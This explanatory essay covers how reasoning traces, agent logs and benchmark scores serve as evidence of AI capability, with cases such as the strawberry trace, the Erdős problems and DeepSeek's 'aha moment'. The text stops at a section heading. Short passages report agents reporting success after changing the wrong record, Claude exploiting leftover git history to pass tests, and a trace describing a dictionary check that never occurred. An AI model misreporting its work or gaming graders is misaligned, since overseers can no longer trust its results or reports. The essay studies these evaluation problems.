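# Reasoning traces and benchmark scores as evidence of what AI models can do

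## What a reasoning trace is, and what kinds of claim it is used to support

A reasoning trace, also called a "chain of thought", is the text a language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its answer. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks on which a grader marked the model's result correct. Researchers use both as evidence of what AI models can do, but the two do not always agree. Some models reach right answers through bad arguments, and some lose points because the test was faulty. How much one trace, or a few dozen, should change an estimate based on a score depends on what someone is claiming about the model.

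### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model is trained further to write at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its model R1. DeepSeek first set an ordinary language model problems and rewarded it for right answers in the required format. The model's responses grew longer as training went on. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek then added training on example traces, some of which human annotators had corrected. The paper warns that the chatty, self-doubting manner of R1's traces may owe a good deal to the choice of examples, which makes a "hmm" in a trace weak evidence of anything.

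A reasoning trace is ordinary text in a scratchpad, according to Ronacher's *What Is Reasoning* (2026). The model emits one marker to open the scratchpad and another to close it, and software routes the text between them into a separate stream. The model then writes its answer with the scratchpad text in its context. R1's traces follow a fairly regular pattern, which Marjanović and colleagues checked on 400 traces. The model restates the problem, works through to an interim answer, and often goes back over that answer several times before it settles.

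### One trace and its grade

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, print R1's full response to a question that became a running joke about language models: how many letters R are in the word "strawberry"? Condensed, the trace runs like this:

1. The word spelled out with its letters numbered, and an R at positions 3, 8 and 9, which makes three.
2. An objection: "But I thought strawberry has two Rs."
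3. Several recounts, which give three again, and more doubt.
4. A suggestion that the correct spelling has only one R after the E.
5. A rejection of that spelling, because the word is "straw" plus "berry" and "berry" has two Rs.
6. The stage direction "[Pretends to check a dictionary]" and a report that the dictionary agrees.
7. One more count, letter by letter, and the answer 3.

Anyone who can spell can check nearly all of this. The numbered list of letters is correct. The spelling with one R is wrong, and the reference to "berry" correctly fixes it. The model had no dictionary to consult, so the line about consulting one describes something that never happened.

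A benchmark grader would compare the final 3 with the correct 3 and record a pass. That is one bit, and it would be the same bit if the model had answered "3" with no working at all. (Whether the written steps actually produced the 3 is a further question, which researchers call faithfulness, and reading the trace cannot settle it.)

R1 can often answer simple letter-counting questions correctly without writing out a count. Dang and colleagues also forced it to answer at once, by closing the scratchpad before it could write anything useful. On a set of letter-counting questions in Chinese, R1 got 99.2% right with its usual reasoning, and the majority vote of 64 instant answers was right on 55.8%. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the figures were 76.7% with reasoning and 3.3% without, so instant guesses can explain very little of that score.

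A wrong answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. *REL* (2024) shows two small models that both answered "2" when asked how many Rs are in "strawberry". One simply stated the number. The other listed possible approaches, spelled the word correctly, copied out the letters "R-R-Y" as its Rs, counted two, then checked again and confirmed two. Both score zero. The trace shows that the second model went wrong when copying out the Rs, where it left out the one in "straw" and included a Y. It is easy to be impressed by the form of a trace, and *REL* seems generous in crediting the longer response with "significantly more sophisticated reasoning" when its check repeated the mistake.

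### Agent logs, and how many runs become one number

Many current tests give the model a task to carry out instead of a question with a short answer. To run them, developers wrap the model in a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control loop that turn it into an agent. The model writes a tool call, such as a database query or a command. The scaffold executes it and returns the result, and the model continues until it submits something. The full record of a run is called an agent log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides its contents into inputs (instructions, tools, the starting state of the environment), execution (reasoning, tool calls, errors) and outputs (the final submission and its grading).

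A log therefore also records what outside systems returned, which a bare trace does not. If R1 had been able to call a real dictionary, the log would include the entry it received. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end a run by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

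*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a benchmark score compresses. Its benchmark has 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, in which an agent deals with a simulated user and a set of business databases. Each model attempts every task 20 times, which makes 10,140 runs per model, each a conversation of many turns. Software then inspects the final state of the databases and passes a run only if every check holds. The score is the average of these pass-or-fail results, which was 66.50% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.36% for GPT-5.4.

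Those two scores are level, given standard errors of nearly two points, but the models did well on different tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 68.12% of its attempts at the travel booking tasks and Claude Opus 5 only 49.95%, while Claude Opus 5 did better in the other four areas. The failed runs also differed. Li and colleagues sorted them using evidence in the logs and found that some agents looked everything up but never made the required change, while others changed the wrong record, sometimes while reporting success. Both kinds of failure score zero, although the difference would matter a great deal to a business.

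### Existence, frequency and inability

Capability means what a model can do with a stated prompt, set of tools, budget and number of attempts. People make at least three different claims about capability, and they often switch between them in the middle of an argument.

An existence claim is a claim that a model can do something at least once. One failed attempt doesn't rule this out, but a genuine success is enough to prove it. A single trace or log is most useful for this kind of claim, because reading it is often the only way to find out whether the success was genuine.

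A frequency claim holds that a model does a thing at a certain rate on a stated set of tasks. Here a single run is nearly worthless, even if someone draws it at random. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will produce a success on one draw in twenty, and a model that succeeds 95% of the time will produce a failure just as often. One observation leaves almost the whole range open. (Things get worse when someone picks the run because of how it turned out.)

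An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot do a task, however it is prompted. One genuine success refutes it. Each failure supports it only slightly, and even 100 independent failures in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3% for the prompt and scaffold tested. Anthropic's engineers treat zero successes in 100 attempts by a leading model as most often a sign of a broken task. Reading the failed runs helps, because a mistake that recurs for a clear reason is better evidence of inability than the number of failures alone, but it still does not cover prompts that nobody tried.

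### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators have two standard measures for repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success on each of five independent attempts at a task (p = 0.5, k = 5). The chance that all five fail is 1/32, so pass@5 is 31/32, or about 97%. The chance that all five succeed is also 1/32, so pass^5 is about 3%. People who want to show that the model can do the task will quote the 97%, but the 3% is more relevant to anyone who has to rely on it.

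Nobody knows p in practice. Evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes, and ask what would happen if they drew k of those n runs at random. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the estimates for one task as

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and then averages each over all the tasks.

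The averaging matters because a benchmark score of 50% can describe very different models. A model may have a 50% chance on every task, in which case pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%. Or it may always solve half the tasks and never solve the other half, in which case pass@k and pass^k are both 50% for any k. Real models fall in between. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small Chinese model, passed 51.70% of its attempts on the benchmark by Li and colleagues. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved practically all of them at least once in 20 attempts and practically none of them every time. The actual figures were 89.35% and 10.93%. So it never solved about a tenth of the tasks, always solved another tenth, and solved the remaining four fifths on some attempts but not others. Whether a reader who opens one log from that middle group sees a success or a failure depends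 a lot on luck.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k, even for a large k, describes repeated attempts by the model as it stands, and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further, using verdicts from their own test environment as the reward, and its single-attempt score rose from 51.70% to 60.78%.

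### When the grade is wrong

The grader's pass-or-fail mark can itself be misleading. A false pass is a run that the grader marks correct even though the model did not do what the designers meant to test. A false failure is a run that the grader marks wrong because of a fault in the task, the grader or the setup.

Anthropic reports a case of false failures. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the computational results of scientific papers. A researcher at the company found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The 42% was therefore far below what the model could do, though some of the 53-point gain may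 have come from the new scaffold rather than from correcting false failures.

A grader can also pass a run that should have failed. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (a record of past changes to the code) left over from earlier attempts at the same task. A grader that checks only the finished code will miss this, but a log lists the commands the agent ran. False passes are the main threat to existence claims, because such a claim can rest on a single pass.

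Leaked test questions are harder to catch. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out, as the designers intended. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, reviewed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. They write that it is "generally unknown" whether better models or leaked data drove such rises, and they call for measures that cover the intermediate steps as well as the answers. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, accordingly treat log reading as a way both to understand what models can do and to find out whether an evaluation worked as intended.

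### Who gets to read traces

All of this depends on being able to read the trace. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs the model can see everything it generates. This is partly why DeepSeek-R1 attracted so much study. OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1 earlier but withheld its traces.

Most commercial developers now do the same. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, says that customers can see how many reasoning tokens a model used, which may be tens of thousands, and can request a summary, but cannot see the tokens themselves. The company's open-weight gpt-oss models are the exception, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to people who host them how to pass on the raw trace. Google used to show the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped. According to VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency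 cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, developers complained that they could no longer diagnose the model's errors.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, states that no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models only if they ask for it. The guide gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, where the summary consists of three correct lines of division that lead to 21. A reader cannot tell from the summary whether the model went straight to the answer or made a slip and fixed it, which is the kind of detail the strawberry trace showed.

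Customers who run agents on these models can log the tool calls, because their own software executes them, but the reasoning between the calls stays with the developer. Outsiders studying how a leading closed model reached a result therefore often have to rely on what the developer chooses to share.

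## Picked successes and picked failures: the Erdős problems and the arithmetic of selection

Developers usually choose to share their successes, while users who post a chatbot's answers online often pick embarrassing mistakes. Either example may be genuine, but a reader may still learn little from it about how often the model succeeds. How much a reader can learn depends on how many attempts there were to pick from.

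### How selection weakens an example

Suppose a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and someone makes N independent attempts. The chance of having at least one success to show is pass@k with N in place of k:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Someone who runs it 100 times will therefore usually have a success to present.

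When the attempts are at different problems, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the product of the chances of failing each problem. For a given average success rate, a mixture of easy and hard problems makes a success more likely. If a model always solves two problems out of 100 and never solves the other 98, its average is still 2%, but anyone who tries all 100 is certain to get a success. The same effect occurs when 100 users each try one problem and post about it only if the model succeeds, even though no user leaves out more than one failure.

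Suppose a strong model succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) and a weak one succeeds once in a hundred attempts (p = 0.01). A reader sees one success and wants to know which model produced it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence from the strong model divided by the probability of seeing it from the weak one. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply their initial odds that it was the strong model by this ratio.

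If someone drew the attempt at random, a success favours the strong model by 0.5/0.01, or 50 to 1. If someone made 500 attempts and showed the best, the strong model would have at least one success with probability 1.00 and the weak one with probability 0.993. The ratio falls to 1.007, so a reader who began with even odds should still have practically even odds.

| Attempts made, best one shown | Strong model has a success to show | Weak model has a success to show | Likelihood ratio |
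|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.096 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.634 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.007 |

The success itself could look identical in every row. What the reader is missing is N, and preferably also the number of successes. If the presenter admitted to exactly one success in 500 attempts, that would rule out the strong model, which should have had about 250. (The same arithmetic applies to companies' best-case demonstrations of agents, and to the well-known excerpt in which DeepSeek's R1-Zero has an "aha moment".)

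### Ten "solved" problems in October 2025

A good deal of the evidence about what AI can do at its best comes from mathematics, and much of the argument has been over one collection of problems. Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician, posed a huge number of problems in scattered papers. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, launched a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open.

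That month Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that the model had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported ten such problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. According to Scientific American, the search began when his colleague Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one problem and got back a reference.

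Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The post is no longer up, but The Decoder preserved its wording. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". In the reply that Fortune (2025) quotes, he explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

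GPT-5 had succeeded ten times at finding obscure papers, which is a different task from solving the problems. Finding them was still useful, since mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved. Sawhney and Sellke later described the work accurately in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), as locating published solutions to ten problems. Anyone who opened one of the ten answers would presumably have seen this at once, because the answer was a reference, but Weil gave his readers only the count.

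### Seven hundred problems, thirteen answers

A team led by Google DeepMind took a more careful approach soon afterwards. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened when they ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia uses Google's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a verifier, also a language model, that judges whether a proposed solution holds up. The numbers shrank as follows:

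1. Aletheia attempted 700 problems.
2. Its verifier flagged 212 responses as potentially correct.
3. Human mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found the other 12 ambiguous.
4. Of the 200, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct. The other 137 were fundamentally flawed.
5. Only 13 (6.5%) answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.
6. Of the 13, four seemed to be new, and nine were already in the literature.

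The 50 responses that were correct but missed the point are false passes in the sense used earlier, and they outnumbered the meaningful successes by almost four to one. A grader who checked only whether the argument proved the statement as written would have passed all 50. Some problem statements contained transcription errors or omissions that made them far too easy. More often, a technical term had two legitimate meanings, and Aletheia used the wrong one without being told which the website meant. One problem, number 75, was faulty in Erdős's own paper.

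In four of the nine cases with earlier solutions, Aletheia seemed to have found its own argument, and the team scanned its reasoning traces to make sure that it had not copied the published one. This check can rule out copying during the run but, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, not the possibility that the model had absorbed the solution in training. Problem 397, one of the four, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

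Feng and colleagues had to choose between solutions even for problem 1051, which they consider the most interesting of the four new results. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution. Four accepted it, but one thought that a step described as following from "standard comparison theorems" was not rigorous enough. The graders never agreed, so the paper uses a solution from a different run. The team thinks that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises.

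It is tempting to divide 13 by 700 and report a success rate of 1.9%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against this. The 13 include solutions that the agent merely located, and the 700 were open only in the sense that Bloom knew of no solution. Counting just the four new results gives 0.6%. There is an error in the other direction too, because nobody graded the 488 responses that the verifier rejected, and some may have been right. And the count of new results was not stable. It had once stood at nine, and it fell as experts and then the public found earlier solutions. (The survey itself puts it at five, presumably from an earlier version of the paper.)

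By the formula above, a tool with a 0.6% chance of solving each of 700 problems has about a 98% chance of solving at least one, which is enough for a headline. If DeepMind had announced only its solution to problem 1051, readers could not have told whether the system solves 0.6% of the problems it attempts or most of them.

### The failures that nobody reports

Companies and individual users rarely publish the other 99%. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called this one of the biggest biases in judging the success rate of AI tools. People who try an open problem and fail have little incentive to say so, and reports of failure are less likely to spread. Tao pointed to a register in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record attempts on open problems whether or not they succeed. The success rate it recorded on the Erdős problems was about one or two percent. Tao noted that with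 more than 600 problems still open, even this rate produces an impressive number of contributions, though mostly on the easier problems.

Some Erdős problems are very easy. Their difficulty varies by "several orders of magnitude", in Tao's words as reported by The Decoder, and a problem unsolved for 50 years may be one that nobody seriously tried. An example from the same week shows how quickly a picked success can come to look less impressive. A user solved problem 281 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Feng and colleagues list it among the problems for which a solution later turned up in the literature, although the AI's proof was different.

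By August, Tao was asking for more than failure counts. In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he complained that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and the overlap with earlier literature. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI built a benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Erdős*, to fill most of these gaps. They fixed the list of problems before testing any model. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

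A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none.

The models had improved enormously, although the success rate rose only from the 1–2% that Tao quoted in January to 3%. The January figure covered every problem on the website, including some that the right expert could have solved quickly, whereas the later one covered problems that Bloom had picked for being hard and important. A success rate reported without a description of the tasks can hide progress as thoroughly as a picked success can hide failures.

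OpenAI's announcements show how partial disclosure helps. When the company published ten major results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said that "we did try other major problems without success". Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the remark. Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem. Readers therefore know that OpenAI tried more than ten problems, but not how many more.

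For its much bigger October release, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research*, it posed about 4,000 problems and published 719 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow accordingly put the success rate at under 10% in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). The survey does not treat this as a benchmark score, because a family can contain several related claims and OpenAI selected the catalogue's contents. OpenAI also withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a shared sign error. Still, a success rate of under 10% on about 4,000 hard problems is far more informative than a count of 372 successes with no denominator. It is also more impressive than most people would have guessed a year earlier.

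### When one success is enough

Selection doesn't weaken the claim that a model can solve a problem at least sometimes. A model that cannot solve the problem will never produce a genuine solution, whether it makes 500 attempts or 500 million, so one genuine solution is enough to support the claim. Selection does make it hard to tell whether the model succeeds 50% of the time or 1%.

This argument holds only if the success is genuine. If the model can never solve the problem but the grader wrongly passes 1% of its failed attempts, there is a 99.3% chance of at least one apparent success after 500 attempts, the same as for the weak model in the table. So a picked success supports an existence claim only if the chance of a false pass is small compared with 1/N, which means the check has to be stricter when there are more attempts to choose from. Aletheia's verifier was not nearly strict enough,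 since more than two thirds of the responses that it flagged as potentially correct and that humans could grade were wrong.

In October 2026, proof-checking software, which is about as strict as checks get, confirmed a striking result about 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2^n settings to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that no method can do fundamentally better. More exactly, they proposed that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least about 2^(cn).

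An internal research version of Claude found an algorithm that refutes this, as Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A model at OpenAI found one independently. Both algorithms run in time

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

The exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any c, the exponent eventually falls below cn, so no such constant exists and the hypothesis is false.

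Both companies had their proofs checked in Lean, which guarantees that each step follows and that the steps lead to the theorem in the file. Someone still has to check that it is the right theorem. Aletheia misread 50 problems, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a misread question. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) discusses this gap in detail. OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with its paper. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read both companies' formal statements by hand. Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs within days, and Fortnow concluded in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis "is toast".

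That settles the existence claim. An AI model can refute a central hypothesis of computer science that had stood for 27 years, and this remains true however low the success rate is. People can also accept the result without reading the model's reasoning, because the proof can be checked on its own. Few other uses of traces have this advantage.

In its statement on the origin of the result, Anthropic says that the model found the core algorithm on 16 October "with 14M output tokens and no human input". It doesn't give the number of attempts or list other famous problems on which the same model made no progress. The 14 million tokens could be the total for all attempts or the count for one lucky run out of many, so the statement doesn't establish the model's success rate or how much computation the result took.

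According to *From Solvers to Research*, OpenAI reported about 130 billion output tokens, from some 10,000 agents working at once, for a September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. That is over 9,000 times Anthropic's figure, so the two numbers can't be used to estimate how many tokens a major theorem typically takes.

According to Novaknown, OpenAI's model also found its algorithm on 16 October. This coincidence is slightly more informative, because a one-in-a-thousand fluke is harder to believe when two companies succeed on the same problem at nearly the same time, at least for this problem. But both companies were probably trying their models on many famous problems, and readers hear about the successes.

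### Picked failures

The same arithmetic applies to failures. If a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time and 500 people ask it, the chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer is 1 − 0.99^500, which is again 99.3%. That person posts a screenshot, and thousands of people see a model that apparently can't answer a simple question.

The strawberry question is probably the most famous failure of this kind, and it shows how little can be learned from a screenshot. If "strawberry" is typical of the letter-counting questions that Dang and colleagues put to DeepSeek-R1, a thousand people asking R1 would get about eight wrong answers, any of which could be shared as a screenshot. R1 would fail far more often if it had to answer without reasoning first, and a smaller, older model might too. A screenshot of a wrong answer may come from any of these situations, and it often doesn't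 show which.

Wording can produce failures too. Many of Aletheia's 50 misreadings occurred because the prompt omitted definitions that were on Bloom's website. A missing definition would explain a trivial answer to a famous question at least as well as a lack of mathematical understanding would, but someone could easily have picked one of these answers and presented it as proof that the system doesn't understand mathematics.

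Better evidence on how failures vary from run to run comes from Adamczewski and Bloom, who went back to their 68 conjectures with GPT-6 Astra. They varied the budget and the set-up, so these further attempts don't count towards the benchmark score. The model resolved five conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
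| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most attempts at #548 and #571 failed, so someone who saw only one might have wrongly concluded that the problem was beyond the model. Someone who saw one of the two failed attempts at #1, a question Erdős first asked around 1931, might have made the same mistake. Every successful attempt at these three problems cost more than $300, and so would have failed under the benchmark's own budget. An attempt can also fail because of Lean, if the model finds a correct argument but runs out of money while formalising it.

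The evidence that GPT-6 Astra can't resolve some of the conjectures is weaker than it looks. The researchers made between two and five complete attempts at each of 56 conjectures that it never resolved. Two failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%, and five with a rate as high as 45%. A problem that the model solves one time in three will go unsolved in three attempts about 30% of the time. It would not be surprising if a few of the 56 were like this, but finding out which would be expensive at several hundred dollars an attempt.

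The repeats do strengthen the evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models. Resolving two of 68 conjectures when the others resolved none is weak evidence by itself. But Astra resolved those two, #74 and #126, in all ten attempts, always for less than $300. A model equally good at these two problems would be very unlikely to fail both, as each of the other four did, so even two failures are informative here.

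Failures also go out of date. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist, proved a theorem about quantum games in 2016 and left a stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls trying GPT 5.5 on the stronger version, where "it didn't make very much progress". About a month later, OpenAI had a proof that started from where his paper had left off. His failed attempt was good evidence of what GPT 5.5 could do with his prompt, but a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of the summer.

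## The "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1-Zero: one excerpt and the studies that tested it

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a few lines of algebra written by R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. The excerpt became one of the best-known reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presented it as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its work without being taught how. Later studies of many more traces suggest that the excerpt shows much less than that.

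### The excerpt

The question asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. R1-Zero squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and got

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

This is correct. The paper then skips some lines, after which the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step, returned to the original equation and squared both sides. The excerpt ends with its suggestion to square them again.

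As far as the excerpt goes, the fresh start repeats the old one. The equation factorises as (x² + x + 1 − a)(x² − x − a) = 0. Only one of its four roots satisfies the original equation, so the answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A careless solver might add all four roots and get zero, and R1-Zero may have made and corrected this mistake in the lines that the paper skips. But the excerpt shows no mistake or correction, and it stops before any answer.

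Guo and colleagues linked the excerpt to a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" during training and wrote that the moment "clearly shows" its "self-evolution". They concluded that developers need only provide the right incentives, and the model will develop advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. The version published in Nature that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), keeps both the excerpt and the conclusion.

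The excerpt comes from one of about 5.3 million responses that R1-Zero wrote during training, 512 at each of 10,400 steps. Even if only one response in a million contained a line like this, there would be a 99.5% chance of finding at least one among them.

### Rewarding only the final answer

R1-Zero started out as DeepSeek-V3-Base. This is a base model, which means that it had only learned to continue text, in this case from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek then trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's output and makes high-scoring output more likely. Each step worked roughly like this:

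1. The model wrote 16 responses to the same question.
2. A program checked the final answer and the format of each response.
3. The program compared each response's reward r with the rewards of the other 15, using the formula (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training made every token of the above-average responses more likely and every token of the below-average ones less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format is always correct, each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Individual steps get no scores of their own. When a right response contains "wait", training makes that word more likely along with the rest of the response, whether or not it helped.

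During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when the researchers took the majority vote of 16 answers. Its responses also grew much longer. Three experts listed ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

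These word counts are weaker evidence than the scores because longer responses contain more of most words, and the experts' list includes common words such as "but" and "however". The timing of the spike is also suspicious. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues attribute a jump in both accuracy and length to this change. The higher limit may also have caused the burst of "wait", in which case the burst wasn't a sign of sudden discovery.

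An appendix to the paper also gives a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning taught the model to reflect at all. The training data for DeepSeek-V3-Base included a lot of mathematics and code, and with it "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could have learned to write "wait" from any of this.

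### The base model already did it

Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked this directly in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the same instruction to reason before answering. They then looked for self-reflection in the responses by cross-checking a keyword search against a language model's labels. The base model produced "a decent amount" of self-reflection before any reinforcement learning.

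One response from the base model, to a question about Pascal's triangle, includes the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The model then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. This trace is a better example of an "aha moment" than the one DeepSeek printed, but it came from the model before the training. In another response, the base model writes "Aha!" and then apparently applies the formula for sin 3a to sin(a + 2b), where it doesn't hold.

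R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same questions, so the training seems to have increased self-reflection. But Liu and colleagues found that responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also attributed some of the growth in length to a bias in the training algorithm. Its standard form divides each response's effect by the number of tokens in it, so a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets. This favours long responses when the answer is wrong. They removed this division, along with a second bias in how the algorithm weights easy and hard questions, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up. The length bias can't explain all of the growth, because responses still grew along with the reward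 under the corrected method. How much it affected R1-Zero, which is over 400 times larger than the model they trained, is unknown.

### A million traces from smaller models

This evidence doesn't settle whether reconsidering helps. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied that question on a much larger scale in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three small open models with the same kind of reinforcement learning and saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, every 50 training steps. At each checkpoint, the models made eight attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also did this with 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 boards of Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player frees a car from a crowded grid. In total, the models produced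 more than a million traces.

The researchers counted a "reasoning shift" when a trace contained a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judged that the model had changed its plan. They counted doubtful cases as no shift. By this measure, 6.31% of the traces had a shift.

They reserved the term "aha moment" for something stricter. A problem and a checkpoint k qualify only if three conditions hold:

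1. Prior failure: at every earlier checkpoint, the model's success rate on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. Prior stability: at every earlier checkpoint, the share of its attempts with a shift was below δ₂.
3. Performance gain: at checkpoint k, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃.

The definition requires that the model used to fail at the problem and rarely changed course on it, and that its attempts that change course now succeed more often than its attempts overall. Each threshold was one eighth by default. Across the three kinds of task combined, 1.79% of the samples met the definition.

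This rarity is weaker evidence about R1-Zero than it seems. A model can only have such a moment on a problem it learns to solve, and these models didn't learn to solve many. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 31% to 35% on the mathematics problems during training, while R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME. The test is also hard to pass with so little data. With eight attempts, a success rate below one eighth means no successes, and the third condition may depend on a single trace with a shift.

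### What the pooled figure hides

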